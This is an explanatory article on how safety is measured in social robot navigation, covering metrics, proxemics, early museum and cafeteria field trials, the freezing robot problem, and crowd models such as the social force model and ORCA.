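# How simulated crowd benchmarks came to define safety for social robot navigation

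## What social robot navigation is and how its safety is measured

Social robot navigation is the problem of moving a robot to its goal among people without harming, hindering or disturbing them. The robot may be a museum guide, a hospital cart carrying medicine or a delivery robot on a sidewalk. The problem is hard to solve and hard to test because people, unlike walls, walk, stop, change their minds and react to the robot.

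*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes how navigation is usually split between two planners. A global planner finds a sequence of waypoints to the destination, treating the surroundings as fixed. A local planner then gets the robot safely from one waypoint to the next. Social navigation is mostly handled by the local planner, which repeatedly observes where nearby people are and how they are moving, then picks the robot's next movement. The rule that turns observations into movements is called a policy. An engineer can write one by hand, or a learning algorithm can produce one from practice.

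Mavrogiannis and colleagues also write the task as an optimization problem. Slightly simplified, the robot looks for the path *p* that minimizes

cost(*p*) + λ × social cost(*p*, *q*)

Here the first cost is the robot's own, such as travel time, the social cost covers things like entering someone's personal space, λ is the weight on that social cost, and *q* stands for the paths the robot predicts other people will take. A hard condition also forbids the robot's body from overlapping with a wall or with a person's predicted position. Disturbing someone is allowed but adds to the total cost, and it adds little if λ is small. Because the hard condition uses predicted positions, a path can satisfy the formula and still run into somebody if the prediction is wrong.

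### One encounter in a corridor

Researchers test a policy in episodes, which are single runs that end when the robot arrives, collides or runs out of time. The people in an episode can be volunteers, passers-by or simulated pedestrians, which are software agents usually represented as discs moving across a floor plan. Surveys of the field have found close to a hundred metrics in use. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) narrows these to 19 recommended metrics. Most discussion of safety concerns six measures.

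An invented episode shows how they work. A robot drives 10 m straight down a corridor at 1 m/s. A person starts 8 m ahead and walks straight towards it, also at 1 m/s. Both are discs with a radius of 0.3 m. After three seconds the person stops, takes one second to step 0.7 m to the side, waits for the robot to pass, and starts walking again six seconds into the episode. The robot never slows or turns, and arrives after ten seconds.

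**Success** is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it does not, and the success rate is the average over many episodes. Some benchmarks add conditions. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulator that replays recorded pedestrians, counts an arrival as a success only if the robot touched nobody on the way. The corridor robot succeeds under both definitions.

**Collision rate** has two definitions. Francis and colleagues use the average number of collisions per episode, while many other papers report the share of episodes with at least one collision. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) reports both that share and the total number of collisions. The two definitions give the same result if the first collision ends the episode. If it doesn't, a robot that bumps into three people in one episode and nobody in the next nine has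 a collision rate of 0.3 collisions per episode by the first definition and 10 percent by the second, whereas both rates are zero in the corridor.

**Minimum distance to a person** is the closest the robot gets. The robot passes the waiting person at the five-second mark, when their centers are 0.7 m apart, which leaves 0.1 m between the discs.

**Time to collision** is the time until two bodies would touch if both kept their present speed and heading. Just before the person stops, the gap is 1.4 m and shrinks by 2 m every second, so the time to collision is 0.7 seconds, the minimum for the episode. (The table in Francis and colleagues gives the unit as meters, evidently by mistake. *SocNavBench* uses seconds.) Two seconds later, when the robot is at its closest, the discs are on course to pass without touching, so no collision is predicted. The worst moment therefore differs between the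 two measures. *SocNavBench* recommends reading them together, and gives the example of a robot that follows close behind a crowd walking the same way, where the distance is short but the time to collision is long.

**Discomfort** is the time or distance a robot spends closer to a person than some threshold. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that came with the CrowdNav simulation, defines it as the share of the episode in which the gap is under 0.2 m. For the corridor robot, that is just under 0.8 seconds out of ten, or about 8 percent.

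**Space compliance** is the same idea with an adjustable threshold, but it has been defined in opposite ways. Francis and colleagues define it as the share of the trajectory spent *under* the threshold, so despite the name, lower is better. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the corridor robot scores 17 percent. *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulator, counts the steps at 0.5 m *or more*, so the same drive scores 83 percent and higher is better. If one measures from center to center instead of edge to edge, the robot never comes within 0.5 m of the person.

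The person did all of the avoiding in this corridor, and none of the six numbers reflects that. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) proposes a measure that comes closer, the total time that the robot and the pedestrians take to reach their goals. Francis and colleagues list it as aggregated time. The robot took ten seconds and the person took eleven instead of eight, so the total was 21 seconds when it could have been 18.

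### What "safe" can mean

Francis and colleagues distinguish three senses of safety. Physical safety means that the robot does not hit anyone. Psychological safety overlaps with what they call comfort, the absence of annoyance and stress. The third sense requires that the robot not disrupt social and moral values. A robot that drives between two people in conversation may be unsafe in this third sense even if it neither touches nor frightens them.

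They also warn against a kind of physical harm that involves no contact, where the robot's behavior leads people to injure themselves. Suppose the person in the corridor had twisted an ankle while stepping aside. The collision count would still be zero. (In a simulation the question can't even come up, since a disc has no ankles.)

Set against these senses, the measures cover rather little:

| Measure | Corridor episode | Physical contact | Psychological safety | Social and moral values | Harm without contact |
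|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | Only if a collision cancels it | No | No | No |
| Collisions | 0 | Yes, but not how hard | No | No | No |
| Minimum distance | 0.1 m | Near misses | As a stand-in | No | No |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.7 s | Near misses | As a stand-in | No | A hint that someone had to dodge |
| Discomfort | 8% | No | As a stand-in | No | No |
| Space compliance at 0.5 m | 17% or 83% | No | As a stand-in | Only the norm of keeping one's distance | No |
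| Aggregated time | 21 s | No | No | Only delay to others | No |

The stand-ins are all based on distance, and the reason for using it comes from proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term in 1963. Francis and colleagues define the intimate zone as extending 0.45 m from a person and the personal zone as extending to 1.2 m. If distance is measured from edge to edge, the corridor robot spends about 1.6 seconds in the intimate zone and about 3.1 seconds in the personal zone, counting the time in the intimate zone.

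These distances are not firm. Hall studied how people behave around other people, not around robots, and Francis and colleagues call proxemics a controversial field. The acceptable distance varies with culture and shrinks in a full elevator, and they suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep further away than a guide. Papers also choose their own numbers. The 0.2 m that Chen and colleagues use is less than half of the intimate distance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) sets the intimate zone at 0.25 m, which would cut the corridor robot's time there from 1.6 seconds to about one. It also leaves failed episodes out of its comfort figures, reasonably, because a collision cuts an episode short and distorts the averages. But a policy could then collide often and still score well on comfort in the remaining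 episodes.

A robot can score well on spacing and still collide with people often, so spacing alone can give a misleading picture of safety. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) reports results from a social navigation contest at IROS 2025, a robotics conference. The winning entry kept at least 0.5 m from everyone in 86 percent of time steps, but its human collision rate was 32 percent. The eleventh-place entry had marginally better spacing and a collision rate of 37 percent. The total score weighted success at 0.4, path efficiency at 0.3 and spacing at 0.3. Collisions affected the total only by lowering these three figures.

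### Do the numbers measure what they should?

A measure has construct validity if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. Measures of contact in a simulator almost certainly do, because the program holds the position of every disc. The validity of measures of unease is very much in doubt. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) includes a simulated case in which a robot overtakes a pedestrian, Alice, from behind, avoiding a collision but entering her personal space. Alice does not see the robot, so it is unclear whether anyone would feel uneasy, but a distance measure still registers an intrusion.

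Two groups have recently checked the metrics by asking people. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people in a laboratory, computed 11 metrics for each run, and had 70 people rate the runs from animations. They then grouped the runs once by the metrics and once by the ratings, and compared the two groupings on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. With all 11 metrics, the index was −0.04. The best subset reached 0.54, and three of its five metrics measured closeness to people. This is only weak evidence for using distance as a stand-in, because the researchers searched 2,047 combinations of metrics on 24 runs, and such a wide search will find some good matches by luck.

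Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, used 4,402 rated trajectories, most of them simulated, from 22 raters. On the trajectories held back for testing, the number of collisions with people had a correlation of −0.39 with the human scores (−1 would be a perfect inverse linear relation, and 0 no linear relation). The correlation was −0.32 for time spent within 0.4 m of a person and −0.18 for time within 0.8 m. Minimum distance had practically no linear correlation with the scores (0.01) but a rank correlation of 0.40, presumably because an extra half meter matters a great deal when the robot is close and not at all when it is across the room. A model that the group trained on the ratings reached 0.80, though it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

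Collisions still matter despite these correlations, because hitting someone is a harm however raters judge the rest of the drive, and the raters were scoring the whole drive, not its safety. But the correlations do weaken the case for treating a distance measure as a measure of how people feel. Even the ratings capture those feelings only indirectly, since the raters in both studies watched from above, on a screen. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the experience of sharing a room with the robot.

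Transfer is whether a result from one setting holds in another, for instance whether a policy that is safe in simulation is also safe on a street. A valid measure can still give a result that doesn't transfer. At the 2022 symposium behind the guidelines of Francis and colleagues, some participants described robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers and then ran into visitors. On later review, the likely explanation was that the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. The collision counts were correct, but they depended on people who were used to the robots, much as the zero in the corridor depends on a person willing to step aside.

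### No agreed standard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations and metrics that lets different groups compare their policies on the same terms. It normally comes with baselines, which are existing or deliberately simple methods that a new method should beat. One baseline in *SocNavBench* ignores pedestrians altogether, yet it still reached the goal without touching anyone in 9 of 33 episodes, a success rate of 27 percent.

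Social robot navigation has many benchmarks but no agreed standard. Francis and colleagues found no single reference metric either. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues complain that researchers use whichever metrics they consider relevant, and that benchmarking "can be biased to suit specific research narratives". In November 2026, *RESONATE*, a testbed for service robots, still described the choice of metrics as an open research problem.

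If simulated crowds define safety in this field, they do so by habit rather than by any official rule. Such a habit can start with a small choice, such as reusing a reward function. Chen and colleagues trained their robot with a reward function that penalizes it for coming within 0.2 m of a person, following the formulation of two earlier papers on collision avoidance.

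## 1997 to 2013: robots tested among museum visitors and diners

Before the field had benchmarks, researchers tested robots by running them among people and recording what went wrong. In 1997, a team from the University of Bonn and Carnegie Mellon University installed RHINO, a tour-guide robot, in the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days. It was one of the first robots to work at length among members of the public who had not been prepared for it. RHINO led visitors between exhibits at up to 80 cm/s, a leisurely walking pace. It played music while moving and sounded a horn when people were in its way.

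Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999), in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*, report that RHINO ran for 47 hours, covered 18.6 km and had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. That is one collision every 3.1 km, or about one every eight hours. Only one came from a software failure, when the robot misjudged its own position. The others came from hardware failures, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time, and from objects missing from the robot's hand-made map. These causes suggest that RHINO hit exhibits or furniture rather than visitors, but the team does not say what the robot hit.

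The paper also reports a success rate of 99.75 percent, the share of 2,400 tour requests that the robot fulfilled. Five of the six failures were due to scheduled battery changes, so the collisions barely affected the figure.

Collisions were hard to avoid in the museum. Many exhibits stood in glass cases, which let the light from optical sensors pass through and were too smooth for sonar to detect reliably. RHINO carried laser range finders, a ring of 24 sonars, infrared sensors and touch-sensitive panels, but these still missed some obstacles. The team therefore drew those obstacles into a map by hand, and the software used the map as an additional sensor. Because RHINO's estimate of its own position was always uncertain, the software used the largest distance to an obstacle that was 99 percent likely to be shorter than the true one. If it gave a 95 percent chance to a position 2 m from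 a glass case and a 5 percent chance to a position 0.5 m from it, RHINO would steer as though the case were 0.5 m away.

Many visitors wanted to see if they could break the system, and a map could not help the robot deal with them. They blocked it for long stretches, tried to push it towards a staircase, and lined up side by side so that its sensors would mistake them for a wall. Others kept stepping in front of it just to hear the horn. None of them broke it, but Burgard and colleagues concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on how its users behave, a principle that later work nearly reversed.

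RHINO's successor, MINERVA, operated at a Smithsonian museum in Washington in 1998. Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*, report that it travelled more than 44 km in two weeks at speeds of up to 163 cm/s, about twice RHINO's maximum. Their abstract gives the distance, the speed and the thousands of people the robot met, but no figure for collisions. Burgard (1997), in *Statistics*, a web page of results from four days of RHINO's stay, also gives no collision figure, but reports that the robot reached 1,261 of the 1,265 targets that online visitors set for it. Presumably it was newsworthy at the time that a robot could find its way around a crowded museum at all.

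### People as obstacles

According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, both robots treated people as obstacles that do not react. RHINO mapped a person standing in its way as occupied floor, just as it would a stool. It braked, looked for a way around, and chose another route if it found none after a few seconds. When it estimated its own position, it discarded sensor readings spoiled by people crowding around it.

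RHINO picked out likely people, meaning anything that was not on its map, to honk at them, so Mavrogiannis and colleagues exaggerate a little when they write that these systems "totally ignored the human component". But RHINO did not predict where a person would walk next, or how an approaching robot would change that person's path.

This works well enough when the person stands still or walks past, but it goes wrong when the robot and the person both dodge. When they meet head-on in a corridor, the robot may steer to its left just as the person steps to their right, which is the same side of the corridor. They are still in each other's way, so both move back, and they block each other again. Roboticists call this the reciprocal dance. Mavrogiannis and colleagues trace it to the robot's lack of prediction, which leads it to move in ways that surprise the person, who then reacts unpredictably.

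### The freezing robot problem

Many researchers addressed the lack of prediction by having robots predict how people would move, but they ran into a new problem when crowds became complex enough. The planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

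Pete Trautman's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), explains the reasoning in detail. The planner first predicts each person's movement separately, for instance by assuming that everyone keeps walking at roughly their present velocity. The prediction's margin of error grows because each further step into the future adds uncertainty, with no new observation to reduce it.

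In an invented example, the robot's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. One second ahead, the band that contains the person with 95 percent probability is about 1.2 m wide. Four seconds ahead, it is 4.7 m wide, wider than most corridors. With five or six people, the bands cover the whole floor. The planner scores each path by its length plus a penalty for likely collisions, and since every path crosses somebody's band, standing still gets the best score.

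It looks as though better predictions would solve this, and several groups worked on them. Trautman argues that even perfect predictions would not be enough. In slightly simplified form, the planner looks for the robot path *r* with the lowest

expected cost(*r*) = average of cost(*r*, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) over the predicted paths *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ of the *n* people

If the predictions are perfect, there is only one set of paths to average over, so the expected cost is cost(*r*, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) with everyone's true future path filled in. Each additional person takes up some of the fixed floor space, so as *n* grows, the robot's best available path gets worse until no free path remains. Uncertainty about the people can only add to the cost.

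The problem doesn't require a dense crowd. If three friends walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, they leave no gap, so even with no uncertainty about where they are going, the robot has to drive all the way around them. The mistake is that the predicted paths stay the same whatever *r* is, so the calculation ignores that real people would generally move over. Trautman illustrates this with the tracks of pedestrians who walk side by side and then spread out to let someone through from the other direction.

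### Expecting people to make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together, as one crowd in which everybody avoids everybody else. Their method has the name interacting Gaussian processes. (A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over walking paths.) It starts with the separate predictions, including one for the robot, and multiplies them by a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

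1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they give each other, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a close encounter lowers the factor. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same spot, about 0.4 if they are *h* apart, and 0.99 at three times *h*. A combination of paths in which two agents nearly collide therefore becomes very improbable, while one in which the person and the robot veer slightly to opposite sides stays plausible. The planner picks the most probable combination, has the robot take the first step of its path, observes what people do, and calculates again.

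The danger is that people may not cooperate, as RHINO's visitors often did not. Trautman rejects a cruder model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, the robot is supposed to yield like anyone else. If somebody keeps walking straight at it, perhaps because they haven't noticed it, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will turn, and the robot goes around them. Trautman reports seeing this in trials.

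This is a reasonable answer for a slow robot. But a robot whose planner assumes people will cooperate starts to swerve later than one whose planner assumes they won't, and it still needs room to swerve if they don't. The robot in Trautman's trials could stop from full speed in half a second. At MINERVA's top speed, a robot travels 0.8 m in half a second before it begins to brake.

### The cafeteria study

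In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall. They call the test the first extensive field trial of robot navigation in natural human crowds. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The diners followed no script, although signs at the doors warned them about filming and a robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the planners received tracking data for the five people the robot was most likely to hit.

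Diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot, especially in thicker crowds. The team bulked it out to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a head, a tablet computer for a face and a sun hat. According to the thesis, the hat was there to protect it from the bright overhead lights. People can't make room for a robot they haven't seen, so the results depend on the robot's appearance as well as its software.

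The team compared five ways of driving the robot:

- The noncooperative planner predicted each person's path separately, taking into account which food station the person might be heading for.
- The basic cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes and assumed a single known goal for each person.
- The multiple-goal cooperative planner combined interacting Gaussian processes with predictions about food stations.
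- The reactive planner looked half a second ahead and drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that seemed safe, or stopped.
- Six human operators steered the robot by remote control, as an upper bound on performance.

The team could not let the robot run into people, so it used emergency stops as a substitute for collisions. An operator walked within a few meters of the robot and hit the emergency stop if the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. A run that needed a stop counted as unsafe.

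| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share | Unsafe share, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic cooperative planner | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Multiple-goal cooperative planner | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 (by subtraction) | None, by design | 0% | 0% |
| Human operators | 85 | None, by design | 0% | 0% |

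Trautman and colleagues conclude from the unadjusted figures that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multiple-goal planner. Part of that gap is due to differences in how crowded the runs were. The basic cooperative planner made 32 of its 89 runs in the thinnest crowds, where none of these three planners had an unsafe run, but the noncooperative planner made only 11 of its 126 runs there. The last column uses the paper's counts for each level of crowding to estimate how the cooperative planners would have done in the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative planner. This adjustment reduces the multiple-goal planner's advantage from about threefold to about twofold. The adjustment is rough because it relies on only five runs of the multiple-goal planner in the densest crowds, all of them unsafe.

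The advantage is still considerable, and it appears at most individual densities. At around 0.6 people per square meter, 17 of the noncooperative planner's 21 runs were unsafe, compared with two of the multiple-goal planner's seven. The noncooperative planner's failures also fit the theory. It tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that without trouble.

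A more serious worry is that Trautman, who developed the cooperative planner, was also the operator who decided when it needed an emergency stop in every run. The 1 m rule leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a robot and a diner are "making progress". Trautman acknowledges in the thesis that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd, and tried to behave the same way in every run. That would even out the effect on the diners, but it would not correct any tendency to wait an extra half second before stopping one of the planners.

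The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square meter it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out, which shows why safety figures need a measure of progress beside them. The planner belongs to the same family as RHINO's collision avoidance method, the dynamic window approach, which chooses among the speeds and turns the robot can reach in the next moment. However, the cafeteria version could only drive straight ahead, while RHINO could turn, so the planner's failure in dense crowds is weak evidence of how RHINO's software would have performed there.

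The abstract also states that the multiple-goal planner performed "comparably with human teleoperators" at densities near one person per square meter. This holds for travel time, where the two were close at most densities. It does not hold for safety, since the planner failed in all five of its runs in the densest crowds and the human operators never needed an emergency stop. (They never could, by the study's definition, but Trautman and colleagues also write that the humans did better than the planners at every density.)

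The team also tried and dropped reciprocal velocity obstacles, a rule under which all agents share the work of avoiding each other. In the cafeteria, noisy tracking data made the method so erratic that the robot failed to respond to a single person walking directly at it. Trautman and colleagues also objected that the rule assumes everybody chooses their velocity in a prescribed way, which people do not. A few years later, CrowdNav used the rule's successor, ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), to control its simulated pedestrians.

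As in Bonn, some people chose to play with the robot. One diner came up to inspect it as its software was starting. The robot stopped and began to rotate in search of a clear path. The diner had worked out what it was doing and moved with it to stay exactly in front. The team called this the "robot dance".

### Why nobody could repeat the trials

The cafeteria study took about three months. The team attempted around 800 runs and collected 488, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest. The study needed ceiling cameras, approval from the university's ethics board, the cooperation of a dining hall and an operator beside the robot on every run. At 6 m each, the 488 runs add up to less than 3 km, under a sixth of what RHINO covered in six days.

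The two trials' safety figures are not comparable either. The multiple-goal planner had 21 unsafe runs in at most 650 m of driving, or at least 32 per kilometer, while RHINO had 0.32 collisions per kilometer. The first rate is at least a hundred times higher, but it counts emergency stops at 1 m, which are much milder than collisions, and nobody knows how many of the stopped runs would have ended in contact. The crowds also differed, since RHINO's visitors usually followed behind it on the tour, while the cafeteria robot had to cut through people trying to get pizza.

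A group that copied the cafeteria study's rules exactly would still have had different diners and a different operator, who might have been more or less cautious. It could not have told whether a lower unsafe share came from a better planner or an easier lunch hour. Averaging over hundreds of runs can remove some of this variation within one study, though not all of it, as the adjusted figures show. It could not remove the differences between studies.

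Recordings of pedestrians were easier to share, and Trautman made a large set of tracks public. The thesis also includes ten tests on recorded crowds, done before the cafeteria trials. In each, the planners received a real pedestrian's start and destination and had to find a path through the surrounding people. The cooperative planner tended to go through the same openings as the pedestrian, and the noncooperative planner's paths were on average 9 percent longer. But the recorded crowds had made those openings for a human and could not step aside for a robot, or refuse to, so Trautman considered a live trial necessary.

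## Crowd models and pedestrian recordings borrowed from other fields

Roboticists who wanted the same crowd for every robot could borrow from researchers in three other fields, none of whom were trying to find out how people react to a robot. Physicists were already simulating pedestrians to help plan streets and stations, computer graphics researchers needed crowds for films and games, and computer vision researchers had filmed people on campuses and in pedestrian zones.

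### Walking as a sum of forces

The best-known crowd model dates from 1995. Earlier work had treated a whole crowd as something like a gas or a fluid. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, instead gave every pedestrian an equation of motion, as if forces were pushing the person around:

change in velocity per second = (*v*⁰**e** − **v**)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + fluctuations

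- **The drive towards the goal** is (*v*⁰**e** − **v**)/τ. Here **e** is the direction of the next point on the route, *v*⁰ the desired speed, **v** the present velocity, and τ the time it takes to get back to the desired velocity after a disturbance. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 seconds and gave the pedestrians an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s, so someone starting from a standstill first accelerates at 2.68 m/s².
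- **Repulsion from people** falls off exponentially with distance. With the paper's values, a person standing still pushes others away at 7 × exp(−*d*/0.3) m/s², where *d* is the distance between centers in meters. That is 0.25 m/s² at 1 m and 1.3 m/s² at half a meter. Around a walking person the zone is an ellipse stretched along the direction of walking, because people leave each other room for the next step.
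- **Repulsion from walls** has the same form but is steeper.
- **Attractions** pull people towards friends, street artists or window displays, and fade as interest declines.
- **Fluctuations** are random. They settle ties, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

The model adds up all of these "forces", giving half weight to anything outside the pedestrian's 200-degree field of view. The forces stand for motivations and don't obey Newton's laws. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* points out that two people need not push on each other equally.

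The equation allows two bodies to overlap. If a person tries to walk at 1.34 m/s straight through somebody standing still, the drive and the repulsion balance when the centers are 0.29 m apart, which is a deep overlap for discs with a radius of 0.3 m. Helbing and Molnár knew that a hard limit would be more realistic, but left it out because the pedestrians in their simulations always kept enough distance.

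In those simulations, people walking in opposite directions along a walkway sorted themselves into lanes, about four of them on a walkway 10 m wide. Two groups on opposite sides of a narrow door took turns going through. Real crowds also do these things, and Helbing and Molnár had not programmed either behavior. They intended the software for town and traffic planning, and these results are good evidence that it suits that purpose. Someone deciding how wide a walkway should be needs to know whether lanes will form, but not which way a particular pedestrian dodges. The dodge matters for a robot about to meet that pedestrian, and lanes are poor evidence that the model predicts it correctly, since many different rules for individuals could produce lanes.

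Helbing and Molnár also limit the social force model to standard situations, in which people react automatically from long experience. For complex or new situations, in which people weigh up what to do, they propose probabilistic models of decision-making. Meeting a robot is still new for most people, so it usually belongs in the second category.

### ORCA and the shared effort

ORCA instead has each agent search its possible velocities and pick one that avoids a collision. Van den Berg and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2009 and published it in full in 2011, according to van Toll and Pettré's *Algorithms for Microscopic Crowd Simulation* (2021). ORCA succeeded reciprocal velocity obstacles, the rule that Trautman's team tried in the cafeteria and dropped, and kept that rule's central assumption that any two agents put equal effort into avoiding each other.

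Take two discs, A and B, with velocities **v**_A and **v**_B. Let **p** be the position of B as seen from A, and *R* the sum of the two radii. Only the relative velocity **v** = **v**_A − **v**_B matters for a collision, so one can treat B as fixed and let A move at **v**. The discs collide within a time window of *T* seconds if, at some moment *t* between 0 and *T*,

|*t***v** − **p**| < *R*

On a graph of relative velocities, those that satisfy this condition fill a cone opening towards B. The cone's tip is missing because a very slow approach takes longer than *T* to end in a collision.

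If **v** lies inside the cone, something has to change. Let **u** be the shortest arrow from **v** to the edge of the cone. Its length is the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents the collision, and it makes no difference to the geometry which of the two agents supplies it. ORCA assigns half to each. If **n** is the direction of **u**, A may choose any new velocity **v**′ for which

(**v**′ − (**v**_A + ½**u**)) · **n** ≥ 0

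This is a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. B gets the matching half-plane on the opposite side. If both stay within their half-planes, the relative velocity changes by at least the whole of **u** in the direction **n**, which takes it out of the cone.

In a crowd, each neighbor adds another half-plane, and the agent picks the velocity closest to its preferred one from the region where all the half-planes overlap. Because the boundaries are straight lines, linear programming can find this velocity quickly. If the crowd is so dense that no such region exists, the agent picks the velocity that violates the constraints least.

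A hypothetical head-on meeting shows what the halving does. Two agents, each with a radius of 0.3 m, start with their centers 6 m apart and walk towards each other at 1 m/s each. If neither changes velocity, they collide after 2.7 seconds, within the five-second window. Their relative speed is 2 m/s, and the angle between the edge of the cone and the line joining their centers has a sine of 0.6/6, or 0.1. The smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the cone is therefore 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, almost exactly sideways.

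If both comply, each moves to its own right at 0.1 m/s while keeping practically all of its forward speed. They draw level after three seconds, when each has moved 0.3 m aside. Their centers are then 0.6 m apart, so they brush past each other with nothing to spare. (Anyone using the rule in practice would add a margin to the radii.)

If A makes its half of the needed adjustment but B walks straight on, their centers would pass only 0.3 m apart, so the discs collide.

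Agents in a simulation recompute their velocities several times a second. At each step, A is still on course for a collision and makes half of the remaining change, so the shortfall drops from 30 cm to 15 cm, then 7.5 cm, and so on. At four decisions a second, A has time for about eleven before the discs would meet, and by then the shortfall is less than a millimeter. With a few seconds' warning and open floor, a lone ORCA agent can cope with somebody who ignores it.

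The shortfall can cause a collision when A has too little time to correct it. Suppose B comes around a corner and the centers are only 1.5 m apart when the agents first detect each other. The shortfall again starts at about 30 cm, but A can make only three decisions before the discs touch about 0.6 seconds later, when the shortfall is still 8 cm. Two ORCA agents in the same position would have brushed past each other. A could have avoided B alone by turning 47 degrees at once without slowing down, but under the rule it made only half of that change. A crowd can have the same effect as a corner, since other people's half-planes may rule out the later corrections.

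Real people can also be less helpful than B, for instance by dodging towards the side that A has just chosen. Van Toll and Pettré describe ORCA and its predecessor as methods that "do not necessarily aim for 'human-like' results", and researchers did not begin to test seriously how such assumptions affect a robot's scores until 2020. CrowdNav could deliberately produce the one-sided encounter, because its ORCA pedestrians could be set to ignore the robot.

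### What computer graphics needed from a crowd

According to van Toll and Pettré, most new crowd algorithms appear in computer graphics, followed by robotics. Films and games need many figures that move without obvious mistakes, and games need them in real time. A typical simulation updates every agent ten times per simulated second, so a fast method like ORCA has a clear advantage.

Some simplifications that graphics researchers can accept are a problem in a safety test. Mavrogiannis and colleagues relay three criticisms of crowd simulators from the researchers Fraichard and Levesy: all agents follow the same law, each agent knows the state of every neighbor, and agents may collide as long as the picture still looks right. It does no harm if two extras in the background of a film clip through each other's shoulders, but a safety benchmark exists to count such collisions.

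Plausibility is also a lower standard than accurate prediction. If a simulated pedestrian steps left where the real one would have stepped right, a viewer can't tell, because either step would look fine. But a robot that had learned to expect a step left would end up in the real person's way.

In *Crowds by Example*, Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski (2007) tried to get more varied behavior without using fixed rules. They tracked real pedestrians on video and turned the tracks into a library of examples. Whenever a simulated agent had to decide where to go, the program searched the library for the most similar situation and copied what the real person had done. The abstract describes the results as "seemingly natural behaviors", which also fairly describes the goal.

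Van Toll and Pettré note that in early methods of this kind, agents may still collide, and they have nothing suitable to copy if no example resembles their situation. Encounters with robots are an obvious gap in such a library. The videos stayed in use longer than the method because other researchers adopted them as the UCY recordings.

### The ETH and UCY recordings

*You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009) contributed the other standard dataset, known as ETH. The paper is about tracking, which means following several people through a video without mixing them up. Tracking is easier with a good guess about where each person will be a moment later, particularly when one person disappears behind another.

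ETH has two scenes, called ETH and Hotel, and UCY has three, called Univ, Zara1 and Zara2. Researchers usually treat the five as one benchmark but disagree on how many people it contains. One prediction paper counts 1,950 pedestrians and another counts 1,536, while the table in Mavrogiannis and colleagues adds up to 2,068. Presumably the researchers prepared the videos differently. *MGF* (2024) reports that papers use two different sampling rates for the ETH recordings and divide the data in several ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

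The scenes are moderately busy, averaging 0.31 to 0.40 people per square meter. People walk in nearly straight lines. Mavrogiannis and colleagues compute path efficiency, the straight-line distance divided by the distance walked, and find averages from 91 percent in Univ to 98 percent in ETH.

In the usual test, a program receives eight positions of a pedestrian, covering 3.2 seconds, and has to predict the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. It trains on four scenes and faces the fifth, so that it can't simply memorize a place. Two displacement errors give the score:

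- The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and the true position over all predicted steps.
- The final displacement error is that distance at the last step only.

If a program predicts a straight line and the person drifts another 0.1 m to one side at each step, the error grows from 0.1 m at the first step to 1.2 m at the twelfth. The average error is 0.65 m and the final error is 1.2 m.

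Roboticists have used the same errors to judge planners. As in Trautman's tests on recorded crowds, the planner takes the place of one pedestrian, and the errors measure how far its path strays from the one the person took. The person's true destination is usually unknown, so the point where they left the picture is used instead. The method is attractive because the crowds are real and a recording costs far less than a trial in a cafeteria. But Mavrogiannis and colleagues list several faults in this kind of test, all of them relevant to safety.

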